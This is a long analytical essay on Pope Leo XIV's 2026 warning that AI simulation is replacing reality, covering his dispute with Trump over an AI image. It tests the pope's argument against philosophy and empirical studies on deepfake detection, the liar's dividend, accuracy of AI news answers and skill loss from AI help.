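The timing and subject of the speech suggest a connection. Trump had just used AI to put himself in the place of Jesus, and five days later Leo warned about AI, simulation and truth. Leo's silence about Trump is weak evidence against a connection. According to the National Catholic Reporter, he made no explicit reference to the president or the United States between 13 April and the flight to Angola, but he often criticised the powerful without naming them. In Algiers he had spoken of "neocolonial" powers, and nobody doubted that these included some Western ones. Reuters' *Pope Leo, newly forceful global voice, heads to Angola on Africa tour* (2026) also describes him as speaking with new force on this journey, so he might well have allowed himself an allusion.

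The Yaoundé passage is about the effects of digital life, and Leo says nothing in it about rulers who glorify themselves or about sacred images. In Bamenda, by contrast, he described leaders who spend billions on war and use religion to justify it, so a listener could ask which leaders fit. Leo does call humility the principal virtue at the end of the Yaoundé address, but he was recommending it to professors and students, as popes have long done. That is a weak link to Trump, even though Riley Gaines, a former swimmer who had spoken at Trump's rallies, had said of the picture that "a little humility would serve him well".

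His interest in the subject is also much older than the picture, as his choice of name and his January message show, so the picture isn't needed to explain why he warned about AI at a university. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* only four weeks after Yaoundé, so he almost certainly began it well before 12 April. The line about mining also fits the journey. It came between his Bamenda remark about stolen resources and a speech in Angola on 18 April in which, Martin reports, he blamed a "logic of exploitation" for social and environmental disasters.

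Leo had probably written the Yaoundé speech before the picture appeared, though this is an inference. He called the Bamenda talk one example of a speech prepared in advance, which implies that there were others. The Yaoundé address contains long, exact quotations from Newman and from two documents of Pope Francis, so he did not improvise it. If it was ready at the same time as the Bamenda talk, it was about a week older than the picture and cannot have been an answer to it. He could still have changed the text up to the last minute. The sentence that only AFP reported may be such an addition, and nothing he said on the plane would apply to it, though the idea in it was not new to him.

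All this makes it unlikely that Leo intended the speech as a reply. People can still connect the two, and AFP was entitled to mention the picture as context. But when a headline puts the speech "after Trump's Jesus post", most readers will take "after" to mean "because of".

### Does the picture illustrate his argument?

On the most natural reading of the speech, the picture is a poor example of what worried Leo, whether or not he had it in mind. He feared that simulation would come to stand in for reality and that people would lose the ability to judge. The picture showed Trump in a robe beneath a fighter jet, holding an orb and healing a man, and nobody needed help to see that the scene was not real. Studies of how well people detect fakes use material that could pass for real, and this picture was not meant to. None of the critics quoted above complained that it might fool someone or that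 a machine had made it, and they would presumably have been just as angry at an oil painting of the same scene.

Their response was also close to the opposite of what Leo describes. They looked at the picture, compared it with what they believed and condemned it within hours, which is discernment in the ordinary Catholic sense. Several broke with their own political side to do so, and American evangelicals briefly agreed with the president of Iran, which would not happen if people were sealed in bubbles. The fake report of a coup in Cameroon, or a campaign advertisement that presents invented footage as real, would be a much better example of AI confusing people about what has happened.

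Leo's speech can also be read as a warning that a simulation can do harm without deceiving anybody, which would make Trump's picture more relevant. Leo said that more was at stake than "the risk of error", namely people's relationship with truth. Trump showed millions of people a picture and then told them it was something other than what they could see. His vice president told them it was a joke. A loyal supporter could accept either explanation, and what the picture plainly showed mattered less than whose side one was on. Two days after deleting it, Trump shared another. Iran's embassy in Tajikistan joined in with an AI-generated video in which Jesus punches Trump and throws him into a fiery pit. If simulation becoming "the norm" means that governments argue about a war by exchanging pictures like these, the events of April 2026 give Leo's claim some support.

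The quarrel as a whole fits the speech better than the AI-generated image does. Leo warned that digital life makes real encounter seem unnecessary, and he and Trump conducted their dispute through posts, speeches and remarks to reporters on aeroplanes. In April Trump said a meeting was "not necessary". As late as October, he was one of the last major leaders who had never met or spoken with Leo, according to Hale (2026), an American commentator who writes a newsletter on Leo and US politics.

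The second reading is worth taking seriously, but it gives AI a small part. Politicians offered implausible explanations and avoided their critics long before anyone could generate a picture in seconds. AI made this picture cheap and quick to produce, but the offence lay in what it showed and who posted it. One notorious post by a president is also very weak evidence for or against the claim that digital environments weaken people's judgement, because Leo was talking about the habits of ordinary users over years.

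### The dispute after April

Vance welcomed what Leo had said on the plane. He wrote on X that he was grateful to Leo and blamed the media for constantly stirring up conflict, though he added that real disagreements existed. But on 5 May Trump accused Leo of "endangering a lot of Catholics" over Iran's nuclear programme, and Leo again denied holding the view Trump attributed to him. Secretary of State Marco Rubio then met the pope at the Vatican, and both sides spoke of better relations.

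In another post on 29 May, Trump wrote that someone should explain to the pope that the mayor of Chicago was useless and that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon. The pairing was odd enough that Crux titled its article *Trump’s latest attack on Leo XIV isn’t really about the pope* (2026). In June Leo XIV said that Christians who support war cannot count as truly faithful, and a Greek news site presented the remark as a jab at Trump, the kind of reading Leo had complained about in April.

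By autumn the disagreements had spread to immigration raids and a Pentagon plan to livestream an execution, according to Hale. When Leo had lung surgery in October, Hale noted that Trump and Vance stayed silent while other leaders sent good wishes. On 16 October Leo telephoned Vladimir Putin from his hospital bed to ask for a halt to the fighting around Oleshky, a Russian-occupied Ukrainian city whose civilians had been cut off from food. In *White House Takes Credit for Pope Leo XIV’s Oleshky Ceasefire*, Hale (2026) accuses the White House of claiming credit for the resulting truce. Hale openly supports Leo, so that charge needs some caution.

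The Vatican's diplomats were meanwhile planning for a papal visit to the United States. On 27 October, Archbishop Paul Gallagher, who handles the Holy See's relations with other states, told journalists in Rome that a trip was "very likely" before too long. Glatz (2026), in *Election cycle will influence when pope heads to US*, reports that the American election cycle would affect the date. O'Connell (2026), in *Pope Leo speaks about his health and voting in U.S. elections*, reports that Leo talked about voting in the midterms with reporters on his flight to Uruguay on 6 November, three days after they were held. Schlegelmilch (2026), in *A pope, his bishops, and a rift with Trump*, remarks that a pope who criticises his own president and casts his own vote was unthinkable not long ago.

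McLellan (2026) reports in *Pope Leo says no imminent changes on married priests, Latin Mass restrictions* that on the flight home from Peru on 16 November, Leo kept returning to unity and to his wish to work against polarization in the Church and in society. He had just met Javier Milei, the Argentine president whom many people compare to Trump, and spoke warmly of Milei's willingness to listen. Leo insisted that his message "is not political", although people in some countries try to push him to the right or to the left. He said he talks about *Magnifica Humanitas*. In *Will Leo XIV visit the US next year?*, Altieri (2026) thought Leo would find it hard to keep politics out of an American visit, and on 22 November still could not say whether one would take place in 2027.

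## What does it mean to say that simulation replaces reality?

Simulation replaces reality, in the sense that best fits Leo's published text, when people turn to a digital imitation for something they used to get from other people or from events, and stop minding the difference. The real thing still exists, but they no longer go to it. Most of his argument that this is dangerous does not require religious belief. Its weakest point is the move from step 3 to step 4, because people who never meet outsiders do not necessarily fear them.

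The word "replacement" comes from the sentence that only AFP reported, and it can mean two things. People may mistake an imitation, such as a convincing fake video, for the real thing, or they may know that a chatbot is not a friend and prefer it anyway. Leo XIV (2026) warned about both in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, his January message for the Church's World Day of Social Communications. He wrote that AI can deceive people with fabricated realities, and that people who confide in AI systems instead of each other build "a world of mirrors" around themselves. In Yaoundé he seems to have had the second meaning in mind, because he said digital interaction makes a real encounter superfluous. That can happen to people who have not been fooled, so better detection of fakes would not help them.

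### The argument as five premises

The five steps make different kinds of claim, so they need different kinds of evidence.

1. Persuasive design makes real encounter seem unnecessary. The cause is a matter of design and the effect a matter of psychology. Leo adds a moral judgement, that relationships made up of "functional responses" are a loss.
2. Once simulation is normal, people become worse at discernment. This is a broad claim about psychology.
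3. As people judge less well, their social ties close into bubbles. This is a claim about society.
4. People in bubbles feel threatened by difference and lose the habit of dialogue. The feeling belongs to psychology and the lost habit to social life.
5. Polarization, conflict, fear and violence then spread. This too is about society. It carries a moral judgement, but hardly anyone would dispute it.

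Leo XIV connects most of these claims with causal phrases ("as a result", "thus", "in this way"), but two of the connections have no such phrase. He does not say how persuasive design leads to simulation becoming the norm, or why living in a bubble would make anyone feel threatened.

A causal chain is also less certain than any of its links. If each of the five premises had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent. But the early steps would matter even if the later ones failed. Many would think it bad for people to give up each other's company for a machine's, even if no violence followed.

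### One student, five steps

Suppose a student in Yaoundé gets her news from a social media feed and her advice from a chatbot, which she also talks to on evenings when she is alone. A ranking algorithm, the software that selects and orders the posts in her feed, favours whatever keeps her scrolling. The chatbot answers at once and is nearly always encouraging. Her lecturer is available only during office hours and might tell her that her essay is bad, so she stops going to see him (step 1).

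After some months she no longer asks who filmed a clip, or when. She now judges advice by how helpful it sounds, where she used to judge it by whether it worked (step 2). Her roommate, who is from Bamenda, sees different clips of the separatist war in her feed. They used to argue about the news over dinner, but now each looks at her own phone and doesn't know what the other has seen (step 3).

One evening the roommate mentions a village that soldiers burned. The student has never heard of it and takes the story for separatist propaganda and an accusation against French speakers like herself, so she avoids the subject and soon the roommate too (step 4). One such silence does the country no harm, but suppose thousands of students live like this when a rumour spreads, before an election, that English speakers are hiding weapons in the capital. Few of them have anyone on the other side to ask.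 Some believe the rumour, and a few of those attack someone (step 5).

This story calls for caution because it is easy to tell. Seeing many obvious fakes might have made the student check more rather than less. The chatbot might have told her about the village if she had asked, and her roommate may well use the same chatbot. She might also have already distrusted English speakers because her parents did. Only experiments and surveys can show how often real users end up like her.

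### Error and the relationship with truth

Leo said more was at stake than "the risk of error", and the same student can illustrate what he meant. Suppose she believes a clip shows soldiers firing on a crowd in Douala. A friend finds the original, which is six years old and from another country. If she cares whether the clip is real, she corrects her error by dropping the belief, perhaps with some embarrassment.

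Suppose instead that she shrugs and says the clip shows what soldiers are like anyway. The friend's evidence is just as good as before, but it cannot change her mind because her belief never depended on whether it was true. This is worse than holding a false belief that evidence could correct, even if soldiers in Douala really did fire on a crowd that day, because she has stopped caring whether things are real.

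People can reach the same position through too much doubt. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on AI issued under Pope Francis, warns that deepfakes, AI-made false images or recordings of real people, "cause people to question everything". Someone who doubts everything will dismiss even a genuine recording of a crime, so evidence has as little effect on them as on a gullible person.

Leo's phrase is still probably too sweeping. The student who shrugs about the clip will care very much whether her exam timetable is right. People tend to be careless about truth when a mistake has no consequences for them, which for most people includes much of politics. A change confined to politics would be serious, since step 5 is about politics, but it would be smaller than a transformation in people's whole relationship with truth.

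### Where the idea came from

Three quotations earlier in the address supply the idea of truth that the AI passage relies on. In the first, from *The Idea of a University*, Newman writes that "all phenomena converge" to God. If everything has one source, then truth is one as well, and no group can have a private version. In the second, from his 2017 document on Church universities, Francis borrows Benedict XVI's play on words that truth is *logos* (Greek for word or reason) and creates *dia-logos*, or dialogue. On this view people find truth partly by talking to each other, so losing dialogue (step 4) would in turn weaken discernment (step 2). In the third, from the encyclical *Lumen Fidei*, Francis writes that faith reminds scientists that "nature is always greater" than their formulae. That suggests why Leo thinks a life among simulations dulls judgement, since reality can surprise people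 in ways that nobody designed.

*Antiqua et nova* comes closer to Leo's argument. The two departments feared that children used to chatbots would treat people "in a transactional manner" and see teachers as mere dispensers of information, which is very close to his "functional responses". They also warned that people who substitute technology for relationships with God and with others risk exchanging those relationships for "a lifeless image". The psalm they cite there is about the golden calf, the idol that the Israelites worshipped in the desert. The idea that people swap something living for an image of it is therefore much older than computers, and it was in Church teaching on AI 15 months before Yaoundé.

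The same note gives a different account of polarization, which starts from fabricated content. Fake media make a society indifferent to truth, groups then construct their own versions of the facts, the ties between them weaken, and conflict grows. The departments called deliberate manipulation "even more troubling" than accidental falsehood. AFP's phrase about the use of AI to fan conflict fits that part of the note better than it fits Leo's speech.

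Leo had been working towards this idea since his first days as pope. Eight days after his election, he told ambassadors that authentic relationships are hard to build when the virtual world "takes over unchecked" (Leo XIV, 2025, *Audience with the Diplomatic Corps accredited to the Holy See*). That December, he told a group of Catholic researchers that AI was changing critical thinking, discernment, learning and relationships (Leo XIV, 2025, *Audience of the Holy Father with participants in the Conference*). In January, he told the diplomats that when words lose their connection to reality, people become like two people St Augustine described, who must stay together though neither knows the other's language (Leo XIV, 2026, *Audience with Members of the Diplomatic Corps accredited to the Holy See*). Leo was talking more about diplomacy and ideological language than technology, but the image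 fits step 4 well.

The closest precedent is the message on voices and faces, which he issued two weeks later, in January. He wrote there that chatbots persuade people covertly through "continuous optimization of personalized interaction", which makes it more likely that he meant chatbots when he told the students that interaction "is optimized". The message also contains most of steps 2 to 5, but in a different order. In January he wrote that algorithms group people into "bubbles of easy consensus and easy outrage", which then reduce their ability to listen and think. In Yaoundé he put weak judgement before the bubbles. He did not explain the change, and the January order is easier to defend.

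Step 4 has the least precedent. *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (2026), a document by the Vatican's International Theological Commission published six weeks before the speech, describes digital technology as "a real living environment" and writes of "anxiety, insecurity and fear". But it attributes that fear to the flood of data, which makes the world seem too complex to grasp, and not to bubbles or strangers.

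### Baudrillard and Arendt

This vocabulary resembles that of the French sociologist Jean Baudrillard. In *Simulacra and Simulation* (1981), he described four stages in the life of an image. At first it reflects a reality, then it distorts one, then it hides the absence of one, and finally it has no relation to any reality and refers only to other images. He called this last kind of image a simulacrum, a copy without an original. He argued that people need Disneyland, his best-known example, to be obviously make-believe so that they can go on thinking the rest of America is real.

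Leo doesn't mention Baudrillard in the address or the January message, though his "self-referential circuits" and AFP's sentence about the replacement of reality by its simulation both sound like Baudrillard's fourth stage. Leo had a closer source for "self-referential" in Pope Francis, who often used the word to criticise a Church too wrapped up in itself. The main disagreement between Leo and Baudrillard is that Baudrillard thought there was no longer a reality to go back to, whereas Leo told the students that they were real persons and that creation has a body and a breath. Baudrillard also suggested that people once smashed religious images because they suspected there was no God behind them, only more images, which no pope could accept.

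Leo XIV had quoted Hannah Arendt six months before Yaoundé, though he does not name her there either. Arendt, a German-born political thinker who fled the Nazis, studied Nazi and Soviet rule in *The Origins of Totalitarianism*. *Address of Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the MINDS International Association* (Leo XIV, 2025), a speech to news agencies in October 2025, repeats her warning that the ideal subject of totalitarian rule is someone for whom the distinction between fact and fiction no longer exists. He also told the agencies that "we are not destined" to live in such a world, so he evidently thought people could still avoid it.

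Arendt offers a non-religious reason, missing from the Yaoundé argument, why losing contact with people would damage judgement. In the same chapter she argues that people rely on one another to confirm what they see and hear. Lonely people lose that check, and an ideology that explains everything can then take its place. This could plausibly explain how step 1 leads to step 2. Her later essay *Truth and Politics* (1967) also distinguishes error from a changed relationship with truth. When lies systematically replace facts, she wrote, people lose the sense by which they find their bearings in the real world, rather than simply believing the lies.

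Her cases differ from Leo's because she was writing about governments that lied on purpose and killed people who contradicted them. Leo came close to that in October, when he spoke of those who lie "to rule by dividing". But the process he described in Yaoundé involves no dictator, so her history cannot show that it would end as badly.

### Is a virtual thing unreal?

The philosopher David Chalmers would object to Leo's contrast between simulation and reality. In *Reality+* (2022), he argues that virtual reality is genuine reality. He holds that a virtual object is a real pattern of data in a computer, which exists whether or not anyone is looking at it and affects other things. He grants that a virtual kitten is not a kitten, but he thinks a virtual calculator really calculates and two people who talk through avatars are really talking. He also thinks people could live good and meaningful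 lives in virtual worlds.

If Chalmers is right, digital things can be real, so showing that an interaction is digital is not enough to support step 1. A student in Yaoundé who talks to her sister in France by video is in touch with her sister. Leo's regard for persons "in the flesh" suggests he would rank the call below a visit, as most people would, but a call can be worse than a visit without being a simulation.

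Leo's best reply is that he is worried about who people are relating to. In the January message he said that people must learn to relate to others "who are always different from ourselves". A sister can disagree, get bored or need help at a bad moment, and a companion that a company has tuned to please its customer mostly does not. The Vatican departments went further, holding that no AI application can genuinely feel empathy. Philosophers are divided over whether an AI system could ever have experiences, and Chalmers takes the possibility seriously. Even if one did, an endlessly agreeable companion would give its user little practice with disagreement. Chalmers's objection therefore narrows step 1 but does not defeat it. Leo's complaint holds for contact that removes the other person's independence, but a great deal of digital contact does not remove it.

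### Every medium stands between people and events

People have made complaints like Leo's about much older inventions. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates says that writing will weaken memory and give readers the appearance of wisdom without the substance. He adds that written words are no use in a conversation, because a reader who questions them only gets the same words back. People have also long learned of events through newspapers, photographs and television instead of seeing them directly. Most people who know of the Yaoundé speech know it through a news agency, with the errors that agencies make. Since people have lived among representations for so long without losing their judgement, representations alone are not enough to ruin it.

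One reply is that older media were shared, so two neighbours who read the same bad newspaper could at least argue about the same page. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, accepts that newspapers filter what their readers learn, but he finds personal filtering online more troubling because it differs for each user and is mostly secret. People cannot allow for a filter they do not know about. A second reply reverses Socrates' complaint that a book cannot change its answer. A chatbot can change its answer to suit the reader, which gives it a power to flatter that no book has.

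These are differences of degree, and *Quo vadis, humanitas?* more or less says so. It argues that every tool changes its users, as motorways and fast trains changed where people could live and work, and that tools that act on what and how people think are likely to have deeper effects. That seems right, but Leo still needs evidence that digital environments weaken judgement more than television or a partisan newspaper did, and the address contains none.

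### From bubbles to fear

Nguyen's main argument creates more trouble for Leo, because it concerns the join that he left unexplained. Nguyen separates two things that people usually run together. In an epistemic bubble ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge), members do not hear some relevant voices, often by accident. In an echo chamber they may hear those voices perfectly well, but they have learned to distrust them. An echo chamber in his sense has three features:

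- Members trust each other far more than they trust outsiders.
- They regard outsiders as unreliable, malicious or dishonest, and not merely as unfamiliar.
- To belong, one must share certain core beliefs, which include the reasons for distrusting outsiders.

New information can easily burst a bubble, because the people inside have no particular reason to dismiss what an outsider tells them. In an echo chamber, the same information may strengthen members' distrust, because they expected outsiders to say such things.

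Leo's step 3 describes a bubble, in which social ties "no longer expose us to reality". His step 4 describes an echo chamber, in which people feel threatened by anyone different. Missing information does not by itself produce that feeling. The student in Yaoundé could simply have been surprised to hear about the burned village. For her to hear it as an attack, somebody must already have taught her that people who say such things are enemies. Leo needs a further premise about who does the teaching, and the teacher need not be a machine. Nguyen's main example, taken from the researchers Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, is Rush Limbaugh, an American radio host who told his listeners for years that the mainstream media were untrustworthy.

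Nguyen provides part of a good answer on Leo's behalf. People in a bubble hear agreement more often than they should and become too sure of themselves. Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he compares this to reading many copies of the same newspaper and taking each copy as further proof. Someone that confident may well find disagreement shocking. A bubble also helps a demagogue, because people who know no outsiders cannot check his claims about them. So bubbles could make fear more likely without being enough to cause it, which is a weaker but more believable claim than Leo's.

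Nguyen's account also weakens the link between steps 2 and 3, because bubbles can form even when everyone's judgement is sound. He imagines a man whose friends are all intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. The man learns everything about new opera and ballet from them, but he may not notice that his country is sliding into fascism. Nguyen says that even people inside an echo chamber can reason carefully and still go wrong, because they reason from sources they have learned to trust. If so, weak discernment is only one way into a closed circle, and training in discernment, which is Leo's answer, might not help many people get out.

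### How much of the argument needs God?

Leo's account of truth is openly religious. He told the ambassadors in May 2025 that for Christians truth is "an encounter with the person of Christ himself". In *Meeting with the World of Culture*, delivered at a university in Equatorial Guinea four days after Yaoundé, Leo XIV (2026) called truth "a reality that precedes human beings". A critic could say that the last line of the AI passage would mean nothing to someone who does not believe in Christ, because that person has no such relationship to lose.

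The argument needs only the assumption that some things are true regardless of what anyone wishes, and that people can find out some of them. Courts and newspapers assume this every day. In the same speech in Equatorial Guinea, Leo described the failure in terms an atheist could accept, as an intelligence that no longer tries "to correspond to reality" and twists reality for its own purposes.

A sceptic might also ask whether the Church, which claims to teach the truth, is itself an echo chamber by Nguyen's definition. That definition requires members to learn to distrust outsiders, not just to share beliefs. Churches have taught such distrust at times. But in the passage Leo read to the students, Francis asks for "a reciprocal exchange" between cultures, which is the opposite of teaching distrust.

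Steps 3, 4 and 5 contain no theology, and whether they are true depends on evidence. Step 2 also needs no theology if discernment means weighing evidence and thinking a choice through. But Leo means more than that. He places discernment in the conscience, where he says people find themselves "drawn by the voice of God", and no experiment could measure whether people hear that voice less well.

The claims in step 1 about design and what users come to feel are factual. Only the judgement that something precious is lost depends on what one thinks a person is worth. In the January message, Leo based that worth on the belief that God made human beings in his image, which is why he called faces and voices sacred.

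Some secular thinkers have reached a similar judgement. In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and argued that most would refuse to plug in for life because they want contact with something nobody made for them. This intuition is less secure than he thought, because when the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in such a machine, many chose to stay. A non-believer can still accept step 1 by holding, with Nozick, that contact with real people matters for its own sake. Someone who thinks that only the quality of the experience matters would reject Leo's judgement, but could still fear the polarization he predicts.

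## Do AI and synthetic media weaken judgement and human contact?

They can, but the effects measured so far are mostly small. When ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks, they felt slightly less lonely and met people in person more often. When people let a chatbot solve problems for them, they often did worse once they had to work alone. These trials give modest support to step 1 of Leo's argument, that digital environments make real encounter seem unnecessary, and to a narrow version of step 2, that discernment weakens once simulation is normal. People are also poor at telling AI-made video from real footage, but this is weaker evidence for step 2 than it looks, because a good enough fake will fool people whose judgement has not weakened.

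### Telling real from synthetic

In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 American adults 18 silent clips each (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026). The clips showed everyday scenes, and half came from AI video generators such as OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3. Participants correctly judged whether a clip was real or AI-generated 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They did about equally well with real clips (63.5 per cent) and AI clips (61.5 per cent).

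On average they also predicted their own scores almost exactly, but only because some people's overestimates offset others' underestimates. The weakest quarter expected to get 59 per cent right and got 45, while the strongest quarter expected 64 and got 82. People who were too sure of their verdicts were somewhat more willing to share the clips, though the study can't show that one caused the other.

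How well viewers spot a fake video depends heavily on how it was made. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) had 87 viewers judge whether 36 clips were real or AI-generated, and 60 per cent of the answers were right. Viewers caught 79 per cent of the clips that software had animated from a still image, but only 43 per cent of those that Veo 3 had made from a written description. They also mistook about half of the real nature footage for AI. The paper concludes that viewers tend to assume a clip is synthetic, but its averages suggest they lean slightly towards assuming it is real, since they recognised 64 per cent of the real clips and about 57 per cent of the AI ones.

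Results for still images vary even more. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), Pavão tested 165 people on deliberately difficult pictures, and they scored 54 per cent. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 people averaged 85 per cent when they sorted photographs of real faces from portraits by ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3. Any single figure for how well people spot AI images therefore depends mostly on which images the researchers picked.

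Cloned voices may be the hardest to catch. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* reports an experiment in which listeners heard pairs of recordings and said whether the same person was speaking. The typical listener took a clone for the real speaker in 83 per cent of trials, but mistook two similar-sounding real people for the same person in only 11 per cent, so listeners were not just answering "same" every time. AI faces have sometimes struck viewers as more human than real ones, but Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) did not find that effect with voices in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*.

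Older studies had similarly varied results. *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* cites one in which viewers detected 71 per cent of crude deepfakes but only 24 per cent of the best. Sarfraz and colleagues attribute much the same figure to "meta-analyses", though it comes from a single 2020 study. In *Warning*, an earlier experiment on speech, listeners misjudged a quarter of the clips, and hearing examples of fakes beforehand barely helped them.

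None of this shows that people's judgement has declined, because the fakes have changed. A viewer who caught most deepfakes in 2020 and misses most Veo 3 clips today may be just as careful as before. To test step 2, researchers would have to follow the same people over years, or compare people who live among synthetic media with people who don't. Xue and colleagues' results allow a rough version of the second comparison, and it counts against Leo's claim. The participants who used generative AI most were better than others at spotting AI-generated videos, although they overrated their ability.

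Laboratory tests also leave out most of what people use to judge a recording in real life. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines how social media users reacted to a fake recording of General al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army. An Israeli news presenter posted it in March 2024 and accused the general of ordering an attack on civilians. Only 10.3 per cent of the comments raised the use of AI. Most people distrusted the post, but mainly because it clashed with their politics, and some believed the recording but explained it in a way that suited their side. Many were right to suspect the post, but for reasons that would have led them to reject a genuine recording too. This is closer to Leo's worry about people's relationship with truth than scores for spotting fakes are. Judging news by political loyalty is also an old habit, and the civil war in Sudan gave people strong reasons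 for it.

Researchers know much less about how fakes affect the people who see them. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) searched five databases for *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* and found 2,004 papers, only 22 of which tested how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories or behaviour.

### How a warning can make people reject the truth

Suppose a viewer scrolls through 1,000 clips, 100 of them fake, and judges them as well as the average participant in Xue and colleagues' experiment. She catches 62 of the fakes but also wrongly rejects 329 of the 900 real clips, or about 37 per cent.

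Then she reads a warning that fakes are everywhere. It makes her suspicious enough to catch 80 of the 100 fakes, but no better at telling fake clips from real ones. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such judgements, predicts how many real clips she will wrongly reject as a result. The theory assumes that each clip strikes her as more or less fake, that fakes strike her as somewhat more fake on average, and that she rejects every clip above some cut-off. The warning lowers the cut-off, and because her impressions of real and fake clips overlap heavily, she rejects many more real ones.

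| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes she rejects (of 100) | 62 | 80 |
| Real clips she rejects (of 900) | 329 | 523 |
| Clips she judges correctly (of 1,000) | 633 | 457 |

She catches 18 more fakes but wrongly rejects 194 more real clips, so she now misjudges more than half of all the clips. These numbers are based on one clip in ten being fake. If half were fake, as in the experiments, the same warning would do far less damage.

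A warning that taught people to tell real images from fake ones would work better than one that only frightened them, but this is hard to achieve. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) notes that earlier training had helped people detect deepfakes without helping them recognise real images as real. Warnings about fakes, as well as the fakes themselves, could therefore lead people to "question everything", an outcome the Vatican feared in its 2025 note on AI. Leo's warning could have this effect on a listener who remembered only that simulation is everywhere.

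### The liar's dividend

People embarrassed by genuine evidence benefit when others doubt it. A politician caught in a real scandal can call the report fake and keep some support they would otherwise have lost. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) measured it in *The Liar's Dividend*, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. They tested two kinds of false denial, one that leaves voters unsure what happened and one that rallies loyal supporters against the politician's opponents.

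Both kinds of false denial worked, including with voters of different parties. According to the preprint by Schiff and colleagues, a false denial gained a politician more support than staying silent or apologising did. It worked against written reports of a scandal but largely failed against video. The denials did not lower people's general trust in the media. In another of the team's experiments, a fact-check could cancel the gain in support.

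These results partly support Leo's claim that people's relationship with truth is changing. Voters rewarded a lie about the facts, but they still responded to strong evidence and to correction. The finding about video may not last, since the team first reported it in 2023, before people could generate convincing scenes with Veo 3 or Sora 2. A politician who calls a genuine video fake is now more believable because more videos could plausibly be fake, but new experiments are needed to measure how much this helps him.

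The participants were also Americans answering a survey, so the gain could be larger or smaller in a country like Cameroon. AI images of crowds circulated there in 2025, so either side could plausibly dismiss a genuine photograph of the other's supporters as AI-generated.

### How accurate are AI answers about the news?

People also learn about events through AI assistants that summarise the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest tests of these summaries, reported in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages.

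AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45 per cent of the AI assistants' answers had at least one significant problem. Attributions were missing, misleading or wrong in 31 per cent of answers, and 20 per cent contained major errors of accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

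An answer counted in the 45 per cent may be true but credit the wrong newspaper, so the figure does not mean that almost half the answers were false. The figure for accuracy is a better guide to how often a user would be misinformed. The judges also had a stake in the result, because the assistants reuse their employers' reporting and may take their employers' audiences. The study did not compare the assistants with human summaries, which also have faults, as the news reports of Leo's speech show.

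The EBU found some improvement since an earlier BBC study, but cautioned that the two studies were not directly comparable. Companies have since replaced the models the EBU tested in 2025, so its error rates are probably too high for today's assistants.

AI assistants were still a minor source of news that year. EBU (2025) cites Reuters Institute figures showing that 7 per cent of people who follow news online used assistants for it, as did 15 per cent of those under 25. Mistakes in the assistants' answers make discernment more necessary. Whether assistants also weaken discernment depends on how relying on them affects people's own thinking.

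### What happens to thinking when AI does it

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 Americans. They randomly gave some participants a chatbot for a set of problems, then took it away without warning and had everyone solve the same three problems alone. The chatbot already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply.

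| Task | People analysed | Solved alone after AI help | Solved alone, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably too large because the researchers excluded people who could not solve at least three of the practice problems, and weak participants with a chatbot could reach three by copying its answers. In the repeat, everyone first took a short test without help, and the gap shrank to six points. People who had used AI also skipped more of the final problems, although in the repeat that difference could have been due to chance.

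The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the researchers tested people straight afterwards, so the results don't show whether the loss lasts until the next day or builds up over years. The participants also had little reason to try hard, since their pay did not depend on their answers.

Longer studies in schools have found similar effects. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Those who practised mathematics with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48 per cent better than other students during practice, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a smaller experiment on logic puzzles, in which AI help was cheaper for some participants than for others. People asked for more help when it was cheaper, and those who asked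 did worse after losing it.

But AI can also help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment in which Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 participants an AI assistant. When those participants later worked without it, their scores rose by 0.27 standard deviations, about enough to move a middling student past a tenth of the class, and most of the gain remained a week later. Those who had asked for explanations gained most, while those who had used it to write text for them lost their advantage once it was gone. The paper reports that professional software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz. It also describes an essay-writing experiment with 117 people, in which those who used ChatGPT wrote better essays but did not learn detectably more or less than the rest.

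Leo might recognise his worry in these results, because people got worse at something they had stopped doing for themselves. But the skills they lost were in fractions, puzzles and code, and the studies did not test whether they could judge if a rumour was true or an order was just. Reading comprehension was the tested skill closest to discernment, and Liu and colleagues examined it in the smallest of their three experiments. Step 2 depends on the idea that judgement needs practice as arithmetic does, which is reasonable but for now rests on analogy.

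### Chatbots, loneliness and other people

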